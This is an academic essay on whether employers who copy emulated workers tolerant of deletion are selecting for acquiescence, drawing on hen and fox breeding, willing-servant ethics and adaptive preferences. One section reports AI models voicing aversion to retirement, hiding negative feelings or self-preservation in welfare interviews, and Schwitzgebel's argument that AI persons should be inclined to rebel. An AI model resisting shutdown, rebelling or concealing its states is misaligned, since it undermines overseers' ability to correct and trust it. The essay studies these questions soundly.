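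The selected hens also showed much less feather pecking and cannibalism than a control strain, with no loss of productivity, according to *Improving animal well-being through genetic selection* (Muir and Craig, 1998). The paper says these hens have better welfare in cages because farmers don't need to trim their beaks. Research by Ian Duncan of the University of Guelph, who is quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s*, found that trimming is very painful.

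Evidence from stress hormones is less clear. Cheng, Muir and colleagues (2001) compared the selected hens with a line bred for low productivity and survival. The selected hens had less adrenaline and dopamine in their blood, but corticosterone, the main stress hormone in birds, did not differ significantly. Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tested the hypothesis that the hens would react less intensely to heat and cold, and would therefore lay more eggs and die less often. A farmer would welcome a weaker reaction whether the hen was less distressed or just less reactive, but the difference matters for her welfare.

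Selection almost certainly made life better for Muir's hens by giving them neighbours less likely to peck them to death, but it left them in the same cages. Duncan calls henpecking "a feeding mechanism gone wrong" and says that caged hens mistake one another for food. If so, a hen that no longer pecks may still lack anything to forage for. Low mortality can't establish that hens are faring well either. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, whose study of 6,040 commercial flocks covered 176 million hens, says in *Cage-free hen survival improves with manager experience* (2021) that "what makes animals suffer is not necessarily what kills them".

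An employer who selected whole teams of emulations for output might get a similar benefit, because teams with bullies would do badly. That would improve the workers' lives but show very little about how they felt about deletion, because their employer, not their colleagues, deletes them.

### Foxes selected for tameness

The Russian fox experiment selected directly for how animals responded to a threat. Dmitry Belyaev began it in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. According to *Early Canid Domestication* (1999), by his colleague Lyudmila Trut, a tester offered food to each cub while trying to stroke it. The cubs otherwise had little contact with people, so that tameness would reflect inheritance and not training. The researchers then bred from the tamest, usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females.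 The tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked the testers like dogs, made up 18 per cent of cubs by the tenth generation and 35 per cent by the twentieth.

The foxes' stress hormones changed along with their behavior. After 12 generations, their resting levels of corticosteroids, a group of stress hormones, were slightly more than half those of unselected foxes. After 28 to 30 generations, the levels had halved again. This is good evidence that the tame foxes weren't just hiding their fear. It is weaker evidence that they were happier overall, since low levels might also mean that their stress system responded weakly to everything. The tame foxes also wanted human company but still spent most of their time in cages, so selection may have replaced one source of distress with another.

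Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) criticised the experiment's best-known conclusion, that selection for tameness alone produced floppy ears, spotted coats and other traits of domestic animals. They traced the founding foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had already selected foxes for generations, and found that some of these traits existed before Belyaev started. The criticism mostly doesn't affect the tameness and hormone results. But the experiment is a poor guide to how fast selection would work on a wild population, because its foxes weren't wild to begin with.

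A fox on an ordinary fur farm has good reason to fear people, because they will eventually kill it. A fox bred for tameness suffers less from fear but dies just as early. An employer who selected spurs for their calm might likewise reduce their distress about deletion without reducing the harm it does them.

### The blind chicken problem

Some philosophers have asked whether breeders should go further and breed out the traits that make an animal suffer in its surroundings. Blind hens may be better off than sighted hens in crowded cages, partly because they peck one another less. Thompson (2008), in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement*, uses these hens to discuss "disenhancement", reducing an animal's capacities so that it suffers less. He finds that there are well-structured arguments for it, while those who think it wrong have defended their intuition with fallacies or by assuming what they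 set out to prove. He regards this as a lasting conundrum.

The intuition that it is wrong to breed blind hens is hard to defend. Bernard Rollin's "principle of conservation of welfare" forbids breeders to produce animals that are worse off than their parent stock, and the blind hen meets that standard. It is also hard to say whom the breeder has wronged. Different parents would have produced a different chick, so this hen could never have been sighted. If her life is worth living, the breeder hasn't made her worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

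One explanation of what is wrong is that the farmer had a better option. Suppose a sighted hen in a crowded cage has a welfare of −5, a blind hen in the same cage −2, and a sighted hen in a good yard +3. The farmer is right that the blind hen is 3 points better off than the sighted hen beside her, but changing the housing would have raised the sighted hen's welfare by 8.

Employers of spurs could similarly offer them a short retirement at very low speed instead of searching for people who didn't mind deletion. This would add little to the employers' costs. If the law required every firm to offer it, none could gain by refusing.

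The comparison with blind hens is imperfect because employers who choose a template don't take anything away from her. A lawyer who doesn't mind deletion may have all the capacities of one who does. The comparison would be much closer if people tolerated deletion because they formed weak attachments or cared little about the future. An employer who selected only for tolerance might find many such people.

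### When silence stops being evidence

We can normally learn something about a candidate's welfare from whether she complains. Suppose half of all candidates would find a job distressing, and that in a trial 80 per cent of the distressed candidates complain, as do 10 per cent of the others. If a candidate doesn't complain, the chance that she is distressed falls from 50 per cent to about 18 per cent.

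An employer who copies only candidates who stay silent therefore gets a less distressed workforce than one who chooses at random. But if he makes a million copies of one silent candidate, he learns almost nothing more from their silence. He selected them for it, so they would probably be silent whether or not they were distressed. There is still an 18 per cent chance of distress, and it now applies to all million workers together.

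The evidence gets weaker if the employer tries more training courses on each candidate. Suppose he puts 20 copies of each candidate through different courses, and each distressed copy independently has a 20 per cent chance of coming out silent but just as distressed as before. Nearly 99 per cent of the distressed candidates will then have at least one silent copy. The chance that a silent worker is distressed rises back to almost 50 per cent, so her silence is almost no evidence that she is not distressed.

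The employer doesn't have to intend any of this. A manager who deletes copies that "didn't settle in" is selecting for workers who don't complain, even if he believes he is selecting for contented ones. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly warns against optimizing for what an AI system says about its welfare, and adds that the problem applies to humans too.

### Checks that don't depend on complaint

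A regulator could look at what workers would give up to avoid deletion. Researchers who study hens measure how hard a hen will push to reach a nest, since she can't tell them how much she wants it. A spur could have a small budget to spend on more comfort during the day, more money for her clan, or another week of life. If she said she didn't mind deletion but spent everything on the extra week, her choice would be better evidence than her answer. If she spent nothing on it, that would be reassuring, though a very docile worker might feel she had no right to ask for more time.

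The regulator could test this more directly by privately offering each spur a choice between deletion and slow retirement, and promising that her employer would never learn what she chose. Anthropic gives its Claude AI models a limited way out, which lets them escape abuse but not quit work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic bans ‘cruel’ behaviour against its Claude AI*, the models can end persistently abusive conversations.

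Copying would make such tests unusually precise. The regulator could start 200 spurs from the same state, tell half that their employer was watching and the other half that he wasn't, and offer all of them retirement. If 5 in the first group accepted and 40 in the second did, fear of the employer would be the obvious explanation. But the spurs might suspect that the promise of privacy was part of a test, as Bostrom thinks clever emulations would. Each test would also create 200 people who had to end or retire afterwards, so the regulator would have reason to run as few as possible.

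Internal measures could help when workers hide their feelings. An emulation would have some equivalent of a stress response, and researchers could compare this response in a spur awaiting deletion and in the same person before an ordinary evening at home. Measuring the foxes' hormones served a similar purpose. Many such measures show how aroused someone is more clearly than whether she is happy or afraid, so researchers would have to interpret them alongside her choices.

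Each measure stops working once employers select for good results on it. If a firm copied only spurs who refused retirement, their refusals would soon be as uninformative as their silence. The regulator would therefore need to keep at least one measure that employers cannot use for selection, and change it from time to time.

She could also borrow Muir's idea of an unselected control line. A few hundred people who hadn't been selected for tolerance could each spend a day in the job, then say what they thought of it. Their answers would show what the work was like for ordinary people, and a large gap between their answers and those of the firm's own workers would show how much the firm had relied on finding unusual ones. The comparison wouldn't show whether those unusual workers were content.

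### AI systems that accept their own ending

Developers already have to decide how to interpret an AI system's acceptance of shutdown, although nobody knows whether these systems feel anything. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) point out that many safety measures, including altering a mind and ending its life, would raise serious ethical questions if we used them on humans or other animals. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare. Training a system to accept shutdown combines these two measures. If the system has welfare, its acceptance doesn't show that shutdown is harmless, for the same reasons that a spur's doesn't. Complaints can also mislead. Long told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that Claude was very prone to describing loneliness between conversations and distress at losing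 its memories, but that there were reasons to wonder whether it really felt them.

Anthropic publishes welfare assessments with its new models. Its April 2026 assessment combined interviews, observations of behaviour and probes for representations of emotions inside the model, and later assessments have followed similar procedures. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the newest one, from November 2026. He discusses September's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 at more length in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*. That model expressed the most positive attitude in interviews, but its apparent mood on Anthropic's chat site was positive only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for Opus 5. It also told interviewers that it would be reluctant to voice negative feelings about its situation or "anything that sounds like self-preservation". Anthropic cautions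 that the self-reports mix welfare with character, tone and awareness of being tested in ways it "cannot yet cleanly disentangle", though it doesn't think training necessarily makes them inauthentic.

Mowshowitz agrees that a trained attitude can be authentic, but suspects that training is shaping the reports even if Anthropic doesn't intend it to. At the start of Opus 5.5's training, 40 per cent of its responses weakly supported giving it persistent memory. By the end, almost none supported this for its own sake. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished advocacy essay, reports a similar change between models, with older Claude models strongly averse to being retired and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company, but the same answers could come from models that mind retirement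 less or from models that have learned not to say they mind it.

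## Whether choosing compliant templates is selection for acquiescence

Suppose a regulator found that the nine hundred spurs really didn't mind their work or their deletion. Many people would still think something was wrong with a firm that had filled its offices with workers who would accept whatever it did to them. Philosophers have mostly discussed this worry in the case of robots built to enjoy serving. Only some of their arguments apply to copied people, because the employer of a copied lawyer didn't make her the way she is.

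### The case for willing servants

In *The ethics of robot servitude*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2007) defends building robots that are as intelligent as people and designed to want to do work that humans find unpleasant. He agrees that slavery is wrong, but thinks it involves forcing someone to work against her will. A robot that enjoyed clean laundry as much as humans enjoy sex would want to do the washing, so nobody would have to force it.

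In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a machine that can make a person to any specification. Using it to make an ordinary baby seems to him no worse than fertility treatment, and making someone who dislikes tobacco or loves mathematics seems no worse than trying to raise a child that way. He then imagines making a person whose greatest pleasure is helping others, and then one whose greatest pleasure is doing laundry. He can't find a principled reason to stop at any of these steps. He answers the objection that designed desires aren't free by arguing that natural selection might one day produce people with desires like these, and we would consider them as free as ourselves. The machine could also make an exact duplicate of such a person.

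John Danaher set out the argument in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Its premises are that satisfying people's deepest desires isn't wrong, and that we could create a person whose deepest desire was to serve us and then let them do so. Its conclusion is that, other things being equal, creating such a person isn't wrong. As stated, the argument has a gap, because creating someone with a desire could be wrong even if satisfying a desire they already have isn't. For example, it is kind to give a thirsty person water, but it doesn't follow that we may create someone who is always thirsty.

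Petersen fills the gap with the non-identity problem. Like the blind hen, the laundry robot hasn't lost a better life, because a robot sculptor would have been someone else. Petersen accepts that it may still be wrong to make the laundry robot instead of the sculptor, if the sculptor's life would have been better. But a designer who makes both has only added a contented life to the world. If that were wrong, he argues, the world would also get a little worse whenever a dolphin was born, since a dolphin has even simpler pleasures.

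Petersen's defence has limits. He thinks it clearly wrong to alter an existing person's desires so that she wants to serve. He also holds that nobody may own a servant, and that a servant who reasons its way out of wanting to serve must be free to leave. If people no longer needed clean laundry, he thinks they would still owe the laundry robot some dirty clothes to wash. He admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy" about his conclusion. Because people would have a strong incentive to justify such servitude, he recommends a wide margin for error.

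### Objections to making servants

Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that creating willing servants would impair their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves, even if we grant Petersen nearly every assumption that would help his case. The servants Bales considers are happy, free to leave and never asked to do anything immoral. They have wanted to serve since they came into existence, and they want nothing else.

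One of Bales's arguments is that a robot that exists to please people has no aims independent of theirs. It vacuums because somebody wants a clean room, and drives because somebody wants to be elsewhere. Bales compares it to Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Many people would say that she governs her own life too little, even though she, unlike the robot, has some desires of her own. This argument doesn't apply to a robot that loves doing laundry, whoever the clothes belong to.

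Bales's other reason concerns how the servants came to want it, and does apply to that robot. He borrows an example from Alfred Mele in which a dean hypnotises an easy-going academic, Beth, to make her as industrious as her colleague Ann. The two women now have much the same motives, but only Ann seems autonomous. On Mele's account, an influence compels someone if it gives her a desire that she can't in practice get rid of. Bales prefers to call an influence illegitimate if it involves disrespecting her as an agent, for example by using her as a tool for somebody else's wishes. Biology also shapes our desires, but its influence isn't illegitimate in this sense because biology can't disrespect anyone.

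Bales answers the non-identity argument by pointing out that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table may get her a healthier dinner, but he still wrongs her. Gregory Kavka described a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. Bales agrees with Kavka that this would be wrong even if the child would rather live as a slave than not exist.

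Petersen's duplicate is the best reply to the argument about how the servants came to want to serve. If Bales is right, two people could be identical in every detail, yet only one would be autonomous because a designer made the other. Bales can accept this, since he assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and relations with others. But he acknowledges that this assumption is controversial, and someone who thinks autonomy depends only on what a person is like now can reject it.

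Bartek Chomanski thinks that making such servants may well be immoral, though he argues that criminal law shouldn't forbid it except perhaps when the servants would be extremely servile. He grants that they might be autonomous and that everyone might benefit, but he objects to the designer's attitude. Following Marcia Baron's interpretation of Aristotle, he regards manipulativeness, or being too ready to steer other people towards one's own ends, as a vice. A programmer who leaves a mind with only one career it could realistically want shows this vice, even if the result doesn't count as manipulating anyone. A designer does have to give a mind some desires, as Petersen might answer, but could give it many different ones or leave some to chance.

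Others object that the servants would lack self-respect. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry especially about AI systems that deserve as much consideration as humans but would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators. As Bales explains the argument, a being that would give up its existence to satisfy somebody's trivial wish fails to recognise that it matters as much as that person does. Schwitzgebel and Garza want designers to give such systems self-respect and the freedom to explore values of their own. The argument is less convincing against milder kinds of service. A nurse can devote her life to her patients and still know her own worth, and presumably a robot could too.

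Schwitzgebel later went further, arguing in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* that people with self-respect should be ready to rebel, even violently, if others oppress them badly enough. In *Humanlike* (2026), he says that AI systems with humanlike moral standing should be both able and inclined to rebel if mistreated. This would make them more dangerous, which is one reason willing servants appeal to people who worry about AI safety. *AI Welfare*, MINT Lab's review of recent research, calls creating willing servants a natural response to the tension between keeping AI systems safe and treating them well. It reports that Long, Sebo and Sims found this solution inadequate, because it may be wrong to create beings with servile values even if they enjoy their servitude.

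*Human Flourishing, Servitude, and Why They Are Incompatible* (Ober 2022) sets out an objection developed by the political theorists Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner. A kind master still dominates his servant because he could interfere in her life whenever he chooses. Her freedom depends on his goodwill, so she has to keep watching for a change in his mood. One reply is that the law could take away this power by letting her leave and take him to court, but a right to leave gives her little protection if she would never use it. A master who knows that his servant will stay whatever he does has nearly as much power as before.

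A 2026 argument extends this concern to democracy through a comparison between willing AI servants and North Koreans who learn from early childhood that happiness lies in loyalty to their leader. Their devotion doesn't make the regime legitimate, because the regime produced it. Likewise, if humans built loyal minds and treated their loyalty as consent, a society could be democratic among humans and authoritarian towards everyone else. A defender might reply that democracies also shape their citizens, through schools. But those citizens can later vote to change what the schools teach, whereas a mind that could never question its loyalty couldn't object to its design.

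### What changes when an employer only chooses

An employer who copies the contract lawyer doesn't give her any desires. She came to like her work and learnt to put up with difficult clients years before he heard of her. She also cares about her daughter and her paintings, which have nothing to do with him. Most of Bales's argument therefore doesn't apply to her. His argument concerns servants who have no aims unrelated to serving, and he accepts that a being with broader desires might serve others to some extent and still be autonomous.

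One of his claims seems harder to avoid. He says that a person's autonomy suffers if she has her desires because they serve her creator's interests, and an employer copies the lawyer because her desires suit him. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984), a school class admits only children who can already read. The admissions rule explains why the class is full of readers, but not why any particular child can read. In the same way, the employer's interests explain why his workforce is compliant, but each copy has her compliant desires because of the lawyer's own life.

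The objection does apply to retraining. An employer who puts copies of the lawyer through one course after another until she becomes servile is changing the desires of people who already exist. Petersen regards this as clearly wrong when the new desires would have been against the person's will. His defence of willing servants therefore does not support employers who make an emulation servile and then copy it, and it implies that some of the cheaper methods that might appeal to them are wrong.

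The charge of manipulativeness doesn't depend on altering anyone, and can also apply to choosing among existing people. Every employer looks for people who suit the job, and choosing a patient nurse for a children's ward isn't manipulative, because patience helps her look after the children. But suppose an employer has already decided to delete his workers every evening, and searches ten billion people for somebody who won't object. He wants a worker who accepts deletion so that he won't have to change or defend his plans. That seems to show the attitude Chomanski criticises.

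Where a worker's desires came from also doesn't affect whether she is dominated. A lawyer who formed her own character is just as much in her employer's power if he can delete her whenever he likes. She may notice his power more than a robot that had never wanted anything but to serve.

The non-identity argument is weaker when the employer will fill the job anyway. Suppose a firm will run a thousand instances whichever lawyer it copies. Each compliant instance would have a welfare of 2, while an equally productive but more demanding one would have a welfare of 5 because she would insist on better conditions. Copying the compliant lawyer harms nobody in particular, but it produces a total welfare of 2,000 when the firm could have produced 5,000. This is like making the launderer instead of the sculptor, which Petersen accepts may be wrong. His defence works better at subsistence wages, where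 a firm that met the demanding lawyer's terms might go out of business. The choice would then be between the compliant lawyer's copies and no workers.

Choosing only compliant people also removes the workers whose objections would help everyone else. Suppose one person in twenty would speak up about a particular abuse, and all copies of a person would react the same way. With a hundred templates chosen at random, the chance that somebody speaks up is over 99 per cent. With ten it is 40 per cent, and with one it is 5 per cent, however many copies are made. Selecting for compliance would lower these chances further. The compliant workers may be content to stay quiet, but they would still lose the benefit of having colleagues who object.

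Choosing compliant templates could weaken democracy even though nobody implanted the workers' loyalty. If emulations could vote, a clan of copies from one template that held half the emulations' jobs would also have about half their votes. A population copied from people who seldom challenge an employer might seldom challenge a government either. Humans living under that government would have a reason to care which templates employers chose, even if every worker was happy.

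### Whether an original can consent for her copies

Suppose the lawyer agreed before her scan that her copies would work for a day and then end. Every copy remembers agreeing, so the firm may say that each one is only keeping her promise. Whether the firm is right depends partly on whether a copy counts as the person who made the agreement.

If what matters is continuity of memories and intentions, as Parfit thought, the original's promises might bind a spur much as they would bind the original herself the next day. But even someone who promised to work usually can't be forced to do it. Courts in common-law countries seldom order somebody to perform a contract for personal services, and normally award damages instead. Volunteers in a medical experiment can leave halfway through. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be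 using his freedom to give it up. So even if a spur is the same person as the lawyer, she could still change her mind.

If the spur is a different person from the lawyer, she agreed on somebody else's behalf. We let parents and guardians do this, but expect them to act in the interests of the person they represent. The lawyer may have a conflict of interest. Suppose she survives the scan and receives a fee worth 1,000 to her, while the work makes each of nine hundred spurs worse off by 5. The spurs lose 4,500 in total, but the deal still looks good to her if she considers only her original self, who keeps the fee. If the scan destroys her brain, she has more reason to seek good terms for her copies, though she might still accept poor ones to provide for her family.

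On either view, the original's agreement can't settle what happens to an instance who now refuses, but it can matter in other ways. A clan might owe the firm compensation if its members often backed out, and an employer who had to guess what a sleeping template would want could reasonably start with what she had said.

The agreement also covers only what the original understood. The volunteer in "Lena" approved each of the early copies, but he couldn't have foreseen how strangers would later use them. A firm could partly solve this by waking one copy, showing her a full working day and explaining when she would end. If she agreed, the firm could save her state at that moment and use it as the template. Every spur would then start the day knowing the conditions and having just accepted them. That would be much better evidence of consent than an agreement signed long before, but a spur might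 still feel differently by the end of the day.

A right to withdraw is worthless to a spur unless she has an alternative to deletion. If the firm responds to her withdrawal by deleting her at noon instead of at six, she would do better to keep quiet. Slow retirement would give her an alternative.

A firm could honour every withdrawal and still make the right to withdraw almost meaningless by changing whom it copies. Suppose it starts nine hundred spurs each day, ninety from each of ten templates. Each spur from five of the templates has a one in a hundred chance of withdrawing on a given working day, and each spur from the other five has a one in ten thousand chance. The firm punishes nobody, but stops copying a template as soon as any of its spurs withdraws. After five working days, each of the more independent templates has only about a 1 per cent chance of still being in use, compared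 with about 96 per cent for each of the others. If the firm then fills all the positions from the more compliant group, withdrawals fall from four or five a day to about one every eleven days.

Switching templates when copies object is hard to condemn outright, because it would be cruel to keep copying someone who keeps saying she would rather stop. A decent firm would also ask her why. If she objects to having no break after lunch, the firm could add one, and every later copy would benefit. A firm that only switches templates leaves the problem in place and finds someone who will tolerate it. Loyal spurs would also have a reason not to withdraw, since they would know their clan could lose the work.

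A regulator could weaken this selection by keeping the source of each withdrawal secret. An independent agency might replace a spur who left with another from the same template, so that the firm never learnt which template's copies were leaving. It could then publish the spurs' reasons without identifying them, so that the firm knew what to improve.

### Preferences that people adapt to hardship

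Philosophers have long doubted whether satisfying a preference is good for someone if she formed it because she had no better options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preference changes without his choosing or noticing it, which spares him the frustration of wanting what he can't have. Elster called the result an adaptive preference. He also pointed out that if someone wants to do something she is free not to do, necessity can't have produced her desire.

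Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women in India in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of them, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She didn't protest, because she took this to be the way things were. Nussbaum argues that such acceptance doesn't show that the arrangement was fair. She instead judges the arrangement by a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and having some control over their surroundings.

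Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), is more cautious about overriding what people say they want. She counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and the person would probably change it after living in better conditions and thinking it over. Khader doesn't assume that people with such preferences lack autonomy. They may be making sensible decisions with the few options they have, so anyone who wants to help should start by asking them.

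Accounts of adaptive preference don't seem, at first, to apply to a template. The lawyer's tolerance of deletion didn't come from a firm repeatedly deleting her. She may have grown up with plenty of money and good choices and never worried much about death. If so, her preference isn't adaptive by Elster's standard, because she formed it when she was free and had no need of it. Khader's definition doesn't fit either, since it requires both bad conditions and a good chance that better ones would change the person's mind.

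Employers who search for people willing to accept poor treatment will tend to find those who have had to accept it before. Suppose one person in ten has been through severe hardship, and that this raises tolerance of poor treatment by one standard deviation on average. Tolerance otherwise follows the same bell curve in both groups. If an employer picks someone 1.3 standard deviations above the average for people without such a history, there is about a 20 per cent chance that she has been through severe hardship. At 4.5 standard deviations, the chance is about 86 per cent. An employer who selects for more tolerance therefore profits more from past hardship, even though he didn't cause it.

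Copying would also preserve the preference after the hardship ended. Jayamma might have asked for more after a few years in a better job, which is the kind of change Khader's definition refers to. A spur copied from someone like her exists for only a day and never gets those years. Each morning a new one starts from the same saved state, with the low expectations the original had on the day of the scan.

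The idea of an adaptive preference therefore covers only some templates. It doesn't cover someone born with an unusual indifference to how others treat her, though an employer could exploit her just as easily. To judge both cases the same way, we need to ask what each person's acceptance of her treatment depends on now, as well as how it arose.

### A test for acquiescence

None of these writers offers a test for copied workers. The test proposed here is whether a worker would still accept her treatment if it stopped being good for her. If she would, an employer who chooses her because she accepts it is selecting for acquiescence.

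To apply the test, we imagine the same worker in the same situation being treated worse. Suppose two lawyers each accept 95 out of 100 offers that are good for them, but the first accepts 10 out of 100 offers that are bad for her and the second accepts 90. An employer who had made only good offers couldn't tell them apart. But the first lawyer's acceptance is a useful sign that she is being treated well, while the second's is almost no evidence of this. With copies, a regulator could measure the difference directly, although she would have to make some bad offers and should release anyone who accepted them before the work began.

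The test needs some way to judge what is good for a worker other than whether she accepts it. If welfare is getting what one wants, any order is good for someone who wants above all to obey, and she will always pass. Petersen's case for the laundry robot is strongest on this view. The test is more useful to people who think that pain, friendship or the loss of future life matters whether or not the worker objects. They may still disagree about which offers are bad, and so about who passes.

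The first case is a lawyer who complies because she loves the work. She enjoys finding a precise form of words, and would probably complain if the firm gave her nothing but copying to do. Her willingness to do the work itself therefore doesn't suggest acquiescence, but she might put up with bad conditions to keep doing it. Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The Call of the Wild*, found that zookeepers who felt a strong calling were more willing to sacrifice pay, comfort and their own time, which left them open to exploitation. If the lawyer would draft contracts through pain or exhaustion, an employer who chose her for that reason would be selecting for acquiescence, even though she loved her job.

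A lawyer who complies out of loyalty accepts whatever helps her clan, whether or not it is good for her. She would work in misery if her copies gained enough from it, so she fails the test. This doesn't make her docile, since members of Shulman's loyal groups might fight hard against an employer who harmed the group. She would object if a firm mistreated every member of her clan, so it could safely mistreat her only when the others benefited. Some people would say that helping her clan is part of a good life for her, in which case she fails the test less often, but even they would probably admit that a loyal worker can give up too much.

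Fear gives a clearer result. A lawyer who obeys because she expects punishment will accept any treatment that seems less bad than the punishment, even if it does her no good. If the fear comes from her employer's threats, removing them might be enough to make her refuse bad offers and so pass. If she is so timid that she expects punishment whatever anyone promises, she will still fail under a kind employer. An employer who picked her for her timidity would have selected for acquiescence even if he never threatened anyone.

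The fourth lawyer works cheerfully because she doesn't know that the firm will delete her at six. She may love the work and be well paid, and on those counts she would pass the test. But she hasn't accepted deletion, because nobody has told her about it. The firm could make her ending as bad as it liked without changing how she behaved that day. If it told her the truth and she still agreed, we could apply the test again to whatever reason she gave. An ordinary employee would find out sooner or later, but a spur starts from the same saved state every morning, so a firm could keep 225,000 spurs a year in ignorance with a single lie. It might also look for people who don't ask questions, which would be selecting for acquiescence too.

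An employer who looks only at whether people comply will copy some mixture of these four, and the mixture depends on what he offers them. Suppose one candidate in five is acquiescent and would accept any offer. The others accept every offer that is good for them, and also accept 5 per cent of bad offers by mistake. If the employer offers good terms, everyone accepts and 20 per cent of those who accept are acquiescent, but if he offers bad terms, the share rises to about 83 per cent. Bad terms turn away most of the others, so he can select acquiescent people without wanting to or knowing that he is doing it.
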